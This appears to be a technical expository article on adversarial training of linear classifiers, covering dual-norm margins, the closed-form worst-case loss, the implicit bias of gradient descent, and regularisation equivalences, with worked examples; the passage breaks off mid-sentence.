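# Does adversarial training of linear classifiers maximise the margin?

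## Margins, adversarial perturbations and the worst-case loss

Adversarial training fits a classifier so that small, deliberate changes to an input do not flip its prediction. It moves each training example, within a fixed limit, to the point where the classifier does worst on it, then fits the classifier to the moved examples. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) describes it as the de facto approach to training robust models. It is mainly used on neural networks, where no general formula is known for the trained classifier.

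A linear classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary, and its margin is the distance from that boundary to the nearest training example. Adversarial training of a linear classifier is usually said to maximise the margin, which is also the principle behind the support vector machine, a much older method. Whether this is true depends on how distance is measured and what "maximises" means. The claim is intuitive because small changes cannot carry an example across a boundary that is far from every example.

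### Linear classifiers and distance to the boundary

A linear classifier with weights w computes a score wᵀx, the weighted sum of the coordinates of an input x, and predicts the class sign(wᵀx), either +1 or −1. The boundary is the set of inputs with wᵀx = 0, which is a hyperplane through the origin (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). Textbooks often add a constant b to the score so that the boundary need not pass through the origin. An attack changes x but not b, so everything about attacks still holds with wᵀx + b in place of wᵀx.

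Each training example is a pair (x, y), where the label y is +1 or −1. The product y·wᵀx is positive exactly when the classifier gets the example right. Its size means little by itself, because doubling w doubles the product and changes no prediction. Dividing by the length of w removes this freedom and turns the score into a distance. The Euclidean (straight-line) distance from x to the hyperplane is |wᵀx| / ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. The Euclidean margin of w is the smallest such distance over the training set:

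min y·wᵀx / ‖w‖₂

The formula gives a distance only if w separates the data, that is, classifies every training example correctly. If w misclassifies any example, the minimum is negative.

Straight-line distance is not always the natural measure of an attack. Someone tampering with an image might change every pixel by a small amount, or change a few pixels a lot. The ℓq norms cover these cases. The size of a perturbation δ in the ℓq norm is ‖δ‖q = (Σ|δⱼ|^q)^(1/q). For q = 2 this is ordinary length and for q = 1 it is the sum of the absolute changes. The limiting case, written ℓ∞, is the largest single change. Distances to a hyperplane then obey a simple rule, for which Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, gave the closed form in an arbitrary norm:

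ℓq distance from x to the hyperplane = |wᵀx| / ‖w‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm used to measure the perturbation's size. By definition, ‖w‖p is the largest value of wᵀδ over all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖q ≤ 1, so it is the most that a perturbation of size one can change the score. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other.

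A perturbation δ moves x onto the hyperplane only if wᵀδ = −wᵀx. By Hölder's inequality, |wᵀδ| ≤ ‖w‖p·‖δ‖q, so ‖δ‖q must be at least |wᵀx| / ‖w‖p. Some perturbation always achieves equality, so this bound is the distance from x to the hyperplane in the q-norm.

Two extreme cases show why the dual norm appears. If an attacker may change every coordinate by up to c, the most damaging attack changes each one by the full c in the harmful direction. The score then moves by c times the sum of the absolute weights, which is c‖w‖₁. If the attacker may instead change the coordinates by a total of c, the most damaging attack puts the whole change on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, and the score moves by c‖w‖∞.

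*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) defines the ℓq margin of a classifier as min y·wᵀx / ‖w‖p. This is the size of the smallest perturbation, measured in the attack's norm, that moves some training example to the decision boundary.

### The support vector machine and three losses

The support vector machine picks the separating hyperplane with the largest Euclidean margin. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, date it to Boser and colleagues in 1992, with roots in work by Vapnik and Lerner in 1963. Since rescaling w changes no prediction, one can fix the scale so that the closest training example has y·wᵀx = 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖₂, and finding the largest margin means finding the smallest weights. This is the hard-margin support vector machine:

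minimise ½‖w‖₂² subject to y·wᵀx ≥ 1 for every training example

Some authors define the margin as the full width of the empty strip around the boundary, 2/‖w‖₂, which gives the same solution. In any norm, the separator with the largest ℓq margin is the one with the smallest ‖w‖p under the same constraints. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) credits this equivalence between the most robust, the maximum-margin and the minimum-norm linear classifier to Ben-Tal and coauthors.

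When no hyperplane separates the data, the hard-margin problem has no solution. The soft-margin version lets each example fall short of 1 by an amount ξ ≥ 0 and charges for the shortfall:

minimise ½‖w‖₂² + C·Σξ subject to y·wᵀx ≥ 1 − ξ

The constant C sets the price. At the optimum each ξ is no larger than it has to be, so it equals max(0, 1 − y·wᵀx), and substituting this in removes the constraints. What remains is a penalty on the weights plus a sum of losses, one per example. That loss is the hinge loss, one of three that matter for linear classifiers. With t = y·wᵀx, they are:

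- hinge: max(0, 1 − t)
- logistic: ln(1 + e^(−t))
- exponential: e^(−t)

The hinge, logistic and exponential losses never rise as t grows. The hinge loss reaches zero at t = 1 and stays there, while the logistic and exponential losses keep falling towards zero without reaching it. If the data are separable, multiplying a separating w by ten multiplies every t by ten and lowers both of these losses. No finite w therefore minimises either one, and scaling up w in any separating direction brings them as close to zero as one likes. Since the loss alone does not favour one separating direction over another, any tendency towards a particular direction comes from the optimiser and is called its implicit bias.

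### The worst-case loss in closed form

Adversarial training replaces the loss on each example with the highest loss an imagined adversary could cause by moving that example. Write ℓ for the loss and c for the attack radius, the largest perturbation that the adversary may apply. The problem is then

minimise over w: Σ max ℓ(y·wᵀ(x + δ)), where each maximum runs over all δ with ‖δ‖q ≤ c

The adversary chooses a separate perturbation δ for each example and may use the full radius on every one. It does not change the labels. In practice, training alternates between finding the worst δ for each example under the current weights w and taking a gradient step on the perturbed examples.

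For a linear classifier the inner maximum has an exact solution. Because ℓ never rises as its argument grows, the highest loss occurs where y·wᵀ(x + δ) is smallest. That quantity splits into y·wᵀx, which the adversary cannot affect, and y·wᵀδ, which it can. By the definition of the dual norm, the lowest value of y·wᵀδ over the allowed perturbations is −c‖w‖p. So

max ℓ(y·wᵀ(x + δ)) = ℓ(y·wᵀx − c‖w‖p)

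The adversary subtracts the same amount, c‖w‖p, from every example's score. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) proves the Euclidean case. Feng and Paudice use the ℓ∞ case, in which the logistic loss becomes ln(1 + e^(−y·wᵀx + c‖w‖₁)).

The worst-case perturbation also has an explicit formula. For a Euclidean attack it is −c·y·w/‖w‖₂, which moves the point straight towards the boundary. For an ℓ∞ attack it is −c·y·sign(w), with the sign taken coordinate by coordinate. This is the fast gradient sign method, which shifts each coordinate by c in the direction that locally raises the loss. The method gives the exact worst perturbation for a linear classifier but only an approximation for a neural network.

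This formula makes the linear case tractable because it turns a maximisation nested inside a minimisation into a plain minimisation. If ℓ is convex, as all three losses are, the new problem is also convex, so every local minimum is global. Charles and colleagues also show that the gradient at the worst-case examples, taken with the perturbations held fixed, is a (sub)gradient of the closed-form loss. Adversarial training that alternates between finding these examples and taking a gradient step is therefore gradient descent on that loss.

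The function has kinks. The Euclidean norm has one at w = 0, where no perturbation has any effect, and Li and colleagues avoid it by taking the first step on the clean data. The ℓ1 norm, which goes with ℓ∞ attacks, has a kink wherever any single weight is zero, which is harder to avoid.

The formula implies that the classifier still labels an example correctly after the worst allowed perturbation exactly when y·wᵀx > c‖w‖p, that is, when the example is on the correct side of the boundary and its ℓq distance from the boundary exceeds c. A data set is robustly separable, meaning that a single hyperplane still separates it after every allowed perturbation, exactly when c is smaller than the largest ℓq margin any hyperplane achieves.

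### A data set with two points

Feng and Paudice use a data set of two points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, which is enough to tell the different margins apart. The boundary has to pass through the origin. Without that restriction the problem would be trivial, since a classifier that always answers +1 would get both points right. Adding the mirror images (−1/2, −1/4) and (−1/2, −1/2) with label −1 gives a two-class version with the same margins, because each mirror image has the same value of y·wᵀx as its original.

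To find the maximum-margin separator, take w of length one. The margin is the smaller of the two scores, so it cannot exceed the score of (1/2, 1/4). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that score is at most the length of the point, √(1/4 + 1/16) = √5/4 ≈ 0.559. The two are equal only when w points in the same direction as (1/2, 1/4), so w = (2, 1)/√5. The other point then has score 3/(2√5) ≈ 0.671, so it is further from the boundary. The maximum-margin direction is therefore (2, 1)/√5, with Euclidean margin √5/4. The hard-margin support vector machine returns the same direction, scaled to w = (8/5, 4/5) so that the nearer point has score exactly 1.

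We can also check the worst-case formula here, using w = (2, 1) and an ℓ∞ attack of radius c = 1/4. The nearer point has score 5/4 and c‖w‖₁ is 3/4, so the formula gives a worst-case score of 1/2. To reach it, the adversary lowers both coordinates by 1/4, moving the point to (1/4, 0), which has score 1/2.

Other ways of measuring distance have other winners:

| Direction of w | Euclidean margin | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ1 margin |
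|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.500 | **0.500** | 0.500 |
| (2, 1) | **0.559** | 0.417 | 0.625 |
| (1, 1) | 0.530 | 0.375 | **0.750** |
| (0, 1) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The bold entries are the largest that any direction achieves, not just the largest among these four. The support vector machine's solution, (2, 1), is the most robust only against Euclidean perturbations. A classifier that ignores the second coordinate is more robust against an adversary who can change both coordinates at once.

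### Three claims in one phrase

"Adversarial training maximises the margin" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the margin ends up at least as large as the attack radius c. This follows easily from the closed form. Suppose training brings the total worst-case logistic loss below ln 2, the loss of an example with score zero. No single loss is negative, so each one is below ln 2, and y·wᵀx − c‖w‖p is therefore positive for every example. Every example is then further than c from the boundary in the ℓq norm, whichever optimiser was used.

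The guarantee holds but is often loose. On the two-point data set, with a Euclidean attack of radius 0.25, the directions whose margin exceeds the radius span an angle of about 114 degrees. Raising the radius to 0.55, just below the largest possible margin, narrows that angle to about 21 degrees.

A low worst-case loss does not establish the much stronger claim that adversarial training maximises the margin, as a support vector machine does. With a Euclidean radius c of 0.25, the direction (1, 1) classifies every training point correctly under every allowed perturbation, so scaling it up sends the worst-case logistic loss to zero. Its margin is 0.530, below the maximum of 0.559 attained by (2, 1), which also sends the loss to zero when scaled up. The stronger claim needs a further argument, either that c is close to the largest possible margin or that the optimiser converges to the maximum-margin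 direction.

The remaining claim is that adversarial training maximises a different kind of margin. One candidate is the ℓq margin. Another is the Euclidean margin of the data set enlarged by all allowed perturbations, min (y·wᵀx − c‖w‖p) / ‖w‖₂, whose maximiser is the robust maximum-margin direction. This second margin depends on both the attack norm and the Euclidean norm. When the attack is itself Euclidean, it equals the ordinary Euclidean margin minus c, so the same w maximises both. Results about Euclidean attacks therefore cannot be used to distinguish maximising the ordinary margin from maximising another kind, which requires a different attack norm.

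Researchers have interpreted this material in four ways. The first is that adversarial training finds the maximum-margin separator, which Li and colleagues prove for gradient descent under Euclidean attacks of suitable radius. The second is that robust training is norm regularisation, with the term c‖w‖p read as a penalty on large weights. Xu and colleagues prove an exact equivalence for the hinge loss on non-separable data, though their adversary has one budget to share among all the examples. The third is that training maximises a margin determined by the attack's norm and radius, which is generally not the support vector machine's margin. The fourth is that the minimum margin is the wrong quantity to look at, because it depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary.

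## The view that adversarial training finds the maximum-margin separator

The case for this view assumes Euclidean attacks and robustly separable data. Under these assumptions, the support vector machine's direction is also the best direction against the attack, and gradient descent converges to it even though the loss contains no margin term.

### A Euclidean attack leaves the best direction unchanged

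A Euclidean attack of radius c subtracts c‖u‖₂ from every score, which equals c when the direction u has length one. The attack therefore lowers every direction's margin by the same amount and cannot change which direction has the largest margin. If u₂ is the maximum-margin direction and γ₂ is its margin, then for every radius c below γ₂, u₂ also has the largest worst-case margin under attack, γ₂ − c.

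On the two-point data set, u₂ = (2, 1)/√5 has margin 0.559 and the direction (1, 1) has margin 0.530, so (1, 1) is about 5% worse on clean data. At attack radius c = 0.5, the worst-case margins are 0.059 and 0.030. The difference is still 0.029, but (1, 1) is now only about half as good. A large radius magnifies small relative differences between good directions, which affects the speed of training.

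None of this shows that training ends up at u₂, because scaling up other directions can also send the worst-case loss to zero. Proving that it does also requires analysing how the optimiser behaves.

### Gradient descent on clean data

The key result concerns training without an adversary. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on the logistic or exponential loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin separator for every linearly separable data set. This holds from any starting point, provided the step size is constant and small enough for the loss to converge.

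The first step in their argument is to show that the weights must grow without limit. Let w* be any separator. The gradient of the loss is a sum over examples, and each term has a negative inner product with w*, because w* classifies every example correctly and the loss always falls as a score rises. The whole gradient therefore has a negative inner product with w*, so it is not zero at any finite w. But gradient descent with a suitable step size drives the gradient of a smooth loss to zero, which can only happen here if every score, and hence the length of w, goes to infinity.

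As w grows, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the gradient. With the exponential loss, each example moves w in the direction yx, with weight e^(−y·wᵀx). Suppose w has length s and points along (2, 1) on the two-point data set. The scores are then 0.559s and 0.671s, so the farther point's weight is e^(−0.112s) times the nearer one's. This factor is about a third at s = 10 and below half a percent at s = 50. In the limit, only the support vectors, the examples at exactly the minimum distance, contribute.

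The limiting direction is therefore a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. These are also the optimality conditions of the hard-margin support vector machine: its solution ŵ is a non-negative combination of the examples with y·wᵀx = 1, and all other examples get coefficient zero. Soudry and colleagues turn this sketch into a precise description of the weights after t steps:

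w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

For almost all data sets the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, and in degenerate cases it grows at most like log log t.

Convergence is slow because, by the formula, the error in direction is roughly the bounded remainder divided by a length that grows only like log t, so it shrinks like 1/log t. The gap between the current margin and γ₂ shrinks at the same rate, while the loss falls much faster, like 1/t. Soudry and colleagues give an example showing that these rates are tight, apart from possible log log t factors. On the two-point data set, the leading term gives w a length of 10 after a few hundred steps, but a length of 50 only after more than a trillion. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, also found how the error depends on the number of examples n. With a constant step size and the exponential loss, it is of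 order ln n / ln t, which is also tight.

The result depends on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues ran Adam, a popular method that rescales the step for each weight separately, for two million epochs on a small data set, and it did not converge to the maximum-margin separator. According to the survey of earlier work in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), Adam converges to the Euclidean maximum margin when its update includes a small stability constant, but without the constant it maximises a margin that divides by the largest absolute weight instead of the length of w.

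The other condition is that the boundary passes through the origin. If a constant input of 1 supplies the intercept b, gradient descent minimises ‖w‖₂² + b² under the margin constraints, whereas the textbook support vector machine minimises ‖w‖₂² alone. An attack weakens the view slightly further, because the adversary cannot change the constant input. It therefore subtracts c‖w‖₂ rather than c times the length of (w, b), so the best direction for (w, b) can depend on c.

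### The same argument under attack

Li and colleagues extend this to adversarial training with a Euclidean attack of radius c < γ₂. They use the exponential loss averaged over n examples, assume that no example is longer than 1, and use a constant step size η after the first step. In the proof, they track the part of w along u₂ separately from the part at right angles to it.

The angle lemma states that every gradient step moves w along u₂ by at least ηL(γ₂ − c), where L is the current worst-case loss. This holds because the step is an average of the perturbed examples y(x + δ), each weighted by its own loss. Each perturbed example extends at least γ₂ − c along u₂, since the clean example extends at least γ₂ and the perturbation can remove at most c. The poster version of *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, by Li, Fang and colleagues, calls this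 the Generalized Perceptron Lemma, after the early learning rule whose convergence proof tracks the same quantity. Combined with a bound on the curvature of the loss, the lemma gives a worst-case loss of order log²t / (ηt(γ₂ − c)²) after t steps. The factor (γ₂ − c)² makes this bound 400 times larger at c = 0.95γ₂ than at c = 0.

The sideways part of w stays below a constant K throughout training. If w drifts sideways, some support vector's score falls, and both its loss and its pull in the opposite direction grow exponentially with the drift. The strength of this correction depends on α, which measures how far the support vectors extend in the least favourable sideways direction. Once the sideways part exceeds (1 + log n)/α, the gradient no longer pushes it outwards.

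This step makes the substantial assumption that the support vectors span the whole space. The two-point data set violates it. Its only support vector is (1/2, 1/4), which points along u₂, so α is zero and the bound is infinite. Moving both points slightly doesn't fix this, because the nearer one is still the only support vector. (Data with more coordinates than examples also fail the assumption as stated, but that failure is milder because training from zero never leaves the span of the examples.) The clean-data theorem of Soudry and colleagues does not need this assumption.

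**The growth of w.** The worst-case score of a support vector is at most (γ₂ − c)‖w‖₂ plus a constant. For its loss to fall like 1/t, that score has to reach about log t, which forces ‖w‖₂ up to about

log t / (γ₂ − c)

compared with log t / γ₂ on clean data. The adversary cancels most of the benefit of making w longer, so w has to become much longer to reach the same loss. At c = 0.95γ₂ the leading term is 20 times larger. As before, the error in direction is at most the sideways part divided by the length, so faster growth means faster convergence.

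**The rate.** A factor of 20 is still only a constant factor, and log t is still a logarithm. To do better, Li and colleagues let c depend on the total number of steps T, with γ₂ − c shrinking roughly like 1/√T. The length of w then reaches about √T up to logarithmic factors, and the error in direction falls to about 1/√T. (The exact gap printed in their theorem is slightly too small: substituted into their bound on the length, it makes the logarithm negative. Enlarging the gap by a constant and a factor of √(log T) fixes this, and the stated rate survives.)

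In theory, this is a large improvement. Ignoring logarithms and the dependence on n, adversarial training needs on the order of 1/ε² steps to bring the direction within a distance ε of u₂, while clean training needs on the order of e^(1/ε). For ε = 0.05, these expressions equal 400 and nearly 500 million. The loss on clean data also falls faster, like exp(−μ√T / log T) for some constant μ, compared with 1/T for clean training.

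### The fast rate needs a radius just below γ₂

In their introduction, Li and colleagues state the fast rate for a "proper choice of c", and the rate depends almost entirely on that choice. If c stays fixed during training, the length of w grows like log t and the direction converges at a logarithmic rate, though with a better constant. Feng and Paudice later studied ℓ∞ attacks at a fixed radius and proved that the direction converges at rate ln ln t / ln t for any constant step size. On the two-point data set with c = 1/4, it converges no faster than that. They state that this part of their analysis extends to other attack norms.

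To use the fast rate, one must set c below γ₂ by an amount of order 1/√T. But γ₂ is the margin of the hard-margin support vector machine, which nobody knows before solving that problem. Choosing c this precisely requires already knowing the largest margin to within about 1/√T, so a longer run needs a more accurate estimate. If c exceeds γ₂, the worst-case loss has a finite minimiser and the problem becomes a different one. The constants add to the difficulty, since the prescribed gap contains a factor n^((1+1/α)/2), which can be very large when α is small.

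Such a radius helps by keeping the gradient large. With a constant step size, each update is proportional to the gradient, and the gradient shrinks with the loss, so clean training slows down as its loss falls. When c is very close to γ₂, the worst-case loss can hardly fall, so w keeps moving.

Dividing each step by the current loss gives the same benefit without an adversary, as one would expect if that is the mechanism. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) uses this step size on clean data, with an additional 1/√t decay, and proves that the margin gap falls like log t / √t. This is about the rate that Li and colleagues obtain with their tuned radius. Ji and Telgarsky reach 1/t with a more aggressive schedule.

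The technique also works in adversarial training. In *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) analyse a version that divides each step by the current worst-case loss. For a Euclidean attack with any fixed radius below γ₂/2, the worst-case margin converges to its largest value at rate log n / T. Nesterov acceleration, a form of momentum, improves this to log n / T² for radii up to γ₂/3.

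| Training | Steps | Euclidean attack radius | Error after T steps, ignoring n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, Soudry and colleagues | constant step size | none | 1/log T |
| Clean, *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* | divided by loss, shrinking | none | log T/√T |
| Clean, Ji and Telgarsky | aggressive schedule | none | 1/T |
| Adversarial, Li and colleagues | constant step size | within about 1/√T of γ₂ | log T/√T |
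| Adversarial, Wang and colleagues | divided by loss | fixed, below γ₂/2 | 1/T |

Wang and colleagues point out that their fastest rates for adversarial training match the fastest known rates for clean training. The exponential speed-up is therefore better understood as a remedy for constant step sizes than as something specific to adversarial training. With Euclidean attacks on separable data, adversarial training still converges to u₂, but so does clean training, so the adversary changes only how quickly gradient descent converges.

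Charles and colleagues, working at the same time as Li and colleagues, also compared gradient descent with other ways of updating the classifier.

### Experiments on four points and on digits

Li and colleagues tested the linear theory on four points in the plane. The points (−0.5, 1) and (2, 1) have label +1, and (−0.5, −1) and (−0.75, −1) have label −1. The maximum-margin direction is (0, 1) and γ₂ = 1. They ran clean training with step size 1 and adversarial training with step size 0.1 and c = 0.95γ₂, each for 25,000 iterations. Under adversarial training the weights grew much faster, their direction approached (0, 1) sooner and the loss on clean data fell far more quickly than under clean training. The worst-case loss fell at about the same rate as the clean loss did in clean training.

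That agrees with the theory, but the run used a fixed radius, so it does not test the schedule behind the 1/√T rate. The run also falls outside the theorem's conditions, because the point (2, 1) has length greater than 1. If the data are shrunk to fit, the prescribed gap at T = 25,000 is larger than γ₂, which leaves no valid radius.

The problem is small enough to estimate the outcome by hand. After 25,000 steps, w should have a length of about 10 under clean training and about 35 under adversarial training. Its direction should be roughly 6 degrees from (0, 1) under clean training and just under 2 degrees under adversarial training. The clean loss depends exponentially on the length of w, so it differs by about ten orders of magnitude between the two. A plot of the clean loss therefore makes the speed-up look much larger than the change in direction does.

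They also ran an ℓ∞ attack with c = 0.5 on the same points for 500,000 iterations, alongside a smooth approximation to it, an attack in the ℓq norm with q = 1000. The two runs behaved similarly. But on this data set the best direction under the ℓ∞ attack is again (0, 1), so the experiment cannot distinguish the support vector machine's solution from a norm-dependent one.

The remaining experiments trained neural networks with one hidden layer to tell apart the handwritten digits 2 and 9 from MNIST. The attacks were Euclidean with radius 2.8 or ℓ∞ with radius 0.1. Since the exact worst perturbation is not available for a network, Li and colleagues approximated it with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input to raise the loss and brings it back within the allowed radius. Adversarial training lowered the loss and raised the accuracy on clean training images faster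 than clean training, but the advantage shrank as the hidden layer got wider. Li and colleagues suggest that wider layers produce larger margins, so the radius should grow too. In further runs with ℓ∞ radii of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, larger radii gave a larger speed-up on both clean training and clean test images.

These runs show that adversarial training can speed up fitting on one easy pair of digits. They are weak evidence about margins, because the plots show loss and accuracy on clean images, not the distance from the images to the decision boundary. Adversarial training may simply have moved the weights further at each step, since perturbed images have higher loss and so tend to produce larger gradients, and both kinds of training used the same very small step size of 0.00001. Tuning the step size separately for each method, or measuring the margin directly, would help to determine whether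 the speed-up is related to the margin.

The existing theory for networks covers clean training. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed a network with two neurons and two training points, at −1 and 1 on a line. Ordinary gradient descent moves the decision boundary to the midpoint, the most robust position, but for almost every starting point the remaining error shrinks only like 1/ln t. The slow rate of clean training is therefore not confined to linear classifiers. Their theorem does not cover adversarial training, so it leaves open whether an adversary would make a network's margin grow faster.

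## The view that robust training is norm regularisation

On robustly separable data, the weights keep growing despite the term c‖w‖p. If no hyperplane separates the perturbed data, the weights stay finite, and the same term acts like the penalty on ‖w‖ in a soft-margin support vector machine. Researchers in robust optimisation, the study of decisions that hold up in the worst case allowed by uncertain data, established an exact version of this link in 2009, years before adversarial training became standard for neural networks.

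### One budget shared by all the examples

Xu and colleagues study an adversary with a total budget: the sizes of its perturbations, summed over the whole training set, may not exceed c. It can move one example by c, or two examples by c/2 each. If the data are not separable, then for every w

largest total hinge loss within the budget = Σ max(0, 1 − y·wᵀx) + c‖w‖p

The two sides are equal at every w, so they have the same minimisers. Bertsimas and Fertis found the linear result independently at about the same time.

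One half of the proof shows that the adversary can increase the total hinge loss by at most c‖w‖p. Moving an example by a distance a lowers its score by at most a‖w‖p, and its hinge loss rises by no more than its score falls. Summed over the examples, the increase is at most ‖w‖p times the total movement, or c‖w‖p.

The other half shows that the adversary can add this much. Since no hyperplane separates the data, every w misclassifies some example. That example is already on the sloping part of the hinge loss, so using the whole budget to push it further to the wrong side raises the loss by exactly c‖w‖p.

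Only the second half of the argument uses non-separability, which guarantees a misclassified example. Any example with a score of 1 or less would be enough, because it is already on the slope of the hinge loss. On separable data, however, w can be scaled up until every score exceeds 1. The adversary then uses part of its budget to bring an example's score down to 1, which adds no loss, so c‖w‖p is only an upper bound on the damage.

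The penalised loss and the worst-case loss can have no minimiser in common. Suppose there is a single example in one dimension with y·x = 1, and c = 0.5. The penalised loss max(0, 1 − w) + 0.5w is smallest at w = 1. The worst-case loss max(0, 1 − 0.5w) is 0.5 at w = 1 and zero for every w ≥ 2.

The shape of the allowed perturbations matters more than how the adversary may divide its budget. The theorem also covers an adversary that may move only one example, by up to c, and every case between that and the full total budget. The penalty is always the largest value of wᵀδ over the perturbations δ allowed for one example, so it depends on their shape. Xu and colleagues give the example of photographs taken under varying background light, where every pixel may change a lot but all pixels change by nearly the same amount. They limit the length of δ to c₁ and its deviation from a uniform change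 to a much smaller c₂. The resulting penalty is heavy on the part of w that responds to uniform brightening and light on the rest, whereas an ordinary norm penalty would treat both parts alike.

### Robustness as an explanation of generalisation

In their abstract, Xu and colleagues call robustness "the reason regularized SVMs generalize well". The more common explanation is that a penalty on ‖w‖ limits how complex a classifier can be, and so how far its error on new data can exceed its training error. Xu and colleagues instead treat the new data as a perturbed copy of the training data.

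Suppose there are m training examples and m test examples from the same bounded region. Cut the region into cells so small that any two points in a cell are within distance c of each other. As m grows, each cell receives nearly equal numbers of training and test examples with each label, so almost every test example can be paired with a training example of the same label at most c away. The loss on the paired test examples is then no larger than the loss an adversary could cause by moving every training example by up to c. This gives

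error rate on new data ≤ average training hinge loss + c‖w‖₂ + γ

where γ comes from the unpaired examples and tends to zero as m grows, for any fixed c. This adversary has a per-sample budget rather than a total one. That does no harm, because the argument needs only the upper bound, which holds for separable data too.

I would not read this as showing that robustness is *the* reason.

 

The number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. For inputs in a ten-dimensional unit cube and c = 0.5, the construction needs about 280 million cells per label, and the proof's probability bound guarantees γ < 0.1 only when m exceeds 300 billion. The result therefore describes a limit and gives little information about training sets of realistic size. Earlier proofs reached the same limit using complexity and stability arguments, so robustness is one of several sufficient explanations. The robustness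 in question is to ordinary variation between samples, which is a weaker requirement than robustness to an attack on each test point.

### A separate budget for each example

Adversarial training lets the adversary move every example by up to c at once. Xu and colleagues consider such per-sample budgets overly conservative as a model of noise, since they assume that the worst disturbance hits many examples simultaneously. With the hinge loss, the objective becomes

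Σ max(0, 1 − y·wᵀx + c‖w‖p)

Here c‖w‖p is inside each hinge, so it contributes to the loss only for active examples, those with a score below 1 + c‖w‖p. The penalty on ‖w‖p therefore has weight c times the number of active examples, whereas under a total budget its weight is c.

A one-dimensional data set with three examples, where y·x equals 2, 1 and −1, shows the difference. The third example is on the wrong side for every positive w, so the data are not separable. The total losses are:

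| w | Clean | Total budget 0.5 | Per-sample budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | **2.00** | **2.25** | 2.75 |
| 2/3 | **2.00** | 2.33 | **2.67** |
| 1 | **2.00** | 2.50 | 3.00 |

Every weight from 1/2 to 1 minimises the clean training loss, because raising the weight within this range reduces the loss on the second example by as much as it increases the loss on the third. A positive total budget below 2 selects the smallest of these weights, 1/2, and a budget above 2 gives zero. The per-sample adversary reduces the three values of y·x to 1.5, 0.5 and −1.5, which makes the best weight 2/3, a solution that no positive total budget gives.

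All positive weights define the same classifier in one dimension, so the two adversaries disagree here only about the length of w. For the hinge loss this is true in any dimension. Write H(v) for the total clean hinge loss at weights v, and set v = w / (1 + c‖w‖p), which points in the same direction as w. Substituting this into the objective gives

worst-case loss at w = H(v) / (1 − c‖v‖p)

Let L* be the smallest value this ratio can take. Then H(v) + cL*‖v‖p is at least L* for every v, with equality when v minimises the ratio. That v therefore also minimises the clean hinge loss plus a norm penalty with coefficient cL*. In the example, L* is 8/3 and the coefficient is 4/3. The penalised solution is 1/2, which matches 2/3 divided by 1 + 1/3.

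Adversarial training with the hinge loss gives the same boundary as a norm-regularised support vector machine, apart from ties, but with a penalty of cL* instead of c, where L* is the final worst-case loss. On non-separable data, cL* takes every positive value as c increases, so the two methods produce the same family of boundaries. On robustly separable data, L* is zero, so the penalty is too, and the direction depends on the optimiser.

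For the logistic loss the correspondence is only approximate. In *Robust Classification*, Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2019) expand the worst-case loss for small c‖w‖p. To first order, the attack increases each example's loss by c‖w‖p times the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. This increase is almost zero for examples that the classifier gets confidently right, so the effective penalty shrinks as the fit improves.

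### An attack radius above the largest margin

Separable data can also be in this regime if the attack is strong enough. Let γq be the largest ℓq margin that any hyperplane achieves. Li and colleagues prove that, for the exponential loss, the worst-case loss has a unique finite minimiser once c exceeds γq. The same weights minimise the clean loss plus λ‖w‖p, for some positive λ that depends on c.

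The exponential loss makes the reason easy to see, because the attack multiplies every example's loss by the same factor, e^(c‖w‖p). Taking logarithms gives

ln(average worst-case loss) = ln(average clean loss) + c‖w‖p

This is a norm penalty with coefficient c, applied to the logarithm of the loss. As w grows along the best separating direction, the log loss eventually falls by γq for each unit of ‖w‖p, while the penalty rises by c. So w grows without limit if c is below γq and stays bounded if c is above it. Comparing gradients shows that λ is c times the average clean loss at the solution.

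The two-point data set, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), shows what happens to the margin. For a Euclidean attack γ₂ is 0.559. Setting the gradient to zero shows that the average of the examples, weighted by their losses, must have length c and point along w. At c = 0.6 this gives w ≈ (4.36, 2.89). Other radii give:

| Euclidean radius c | Direction of w | Euclidean margin |
|---|---|---|
| just above 0.559 | close to (2, 1) | 0.559 |
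| 0.6 | about (3, 2) | 0.555 |
| just below 0.625 | close to (4, 3) | 0.550 |
| 0.625 or more | none, w = 0 | none |

Past γ₂, a stronger attack produces a *smaller* margin. Every direction leaves the nearer point within the attack's reach, so training gives more weight to the farther one. At c = 0.6 the farther point is 0.693 from the boundary and is still classified correctly under attack, while the nearer one is not.

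The last row illustrates a general rule that the best weights are zero for all three losses once c reaches the ℓq norm of the average of yx over the training set. Near w = 0 every example's loss has about the same slope, so a small step w lowers the average loss only if it raises the average score by more than c‖w‖p. Once c is this large, no step does. On the two-point data set, the penalty is therefore active without forcing the weights to zero only for radii between 0.559 and 0.625.

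"Margin" needs a different meaning in this regime. If the clean data are separable, the distance to the nearest example still exists, but training no longer maximises it or guarantees that it exceeds c. If they are not separable, the smallest signed distance is negative for every w. What remains is the soft margin, the width of a zone on each side of the boundary that the classifier tries to keep clear. An ordinary support vector machine charges for every example that is less than 1/‖w‖p on the correct side of the boundary. Under attack the width becomes

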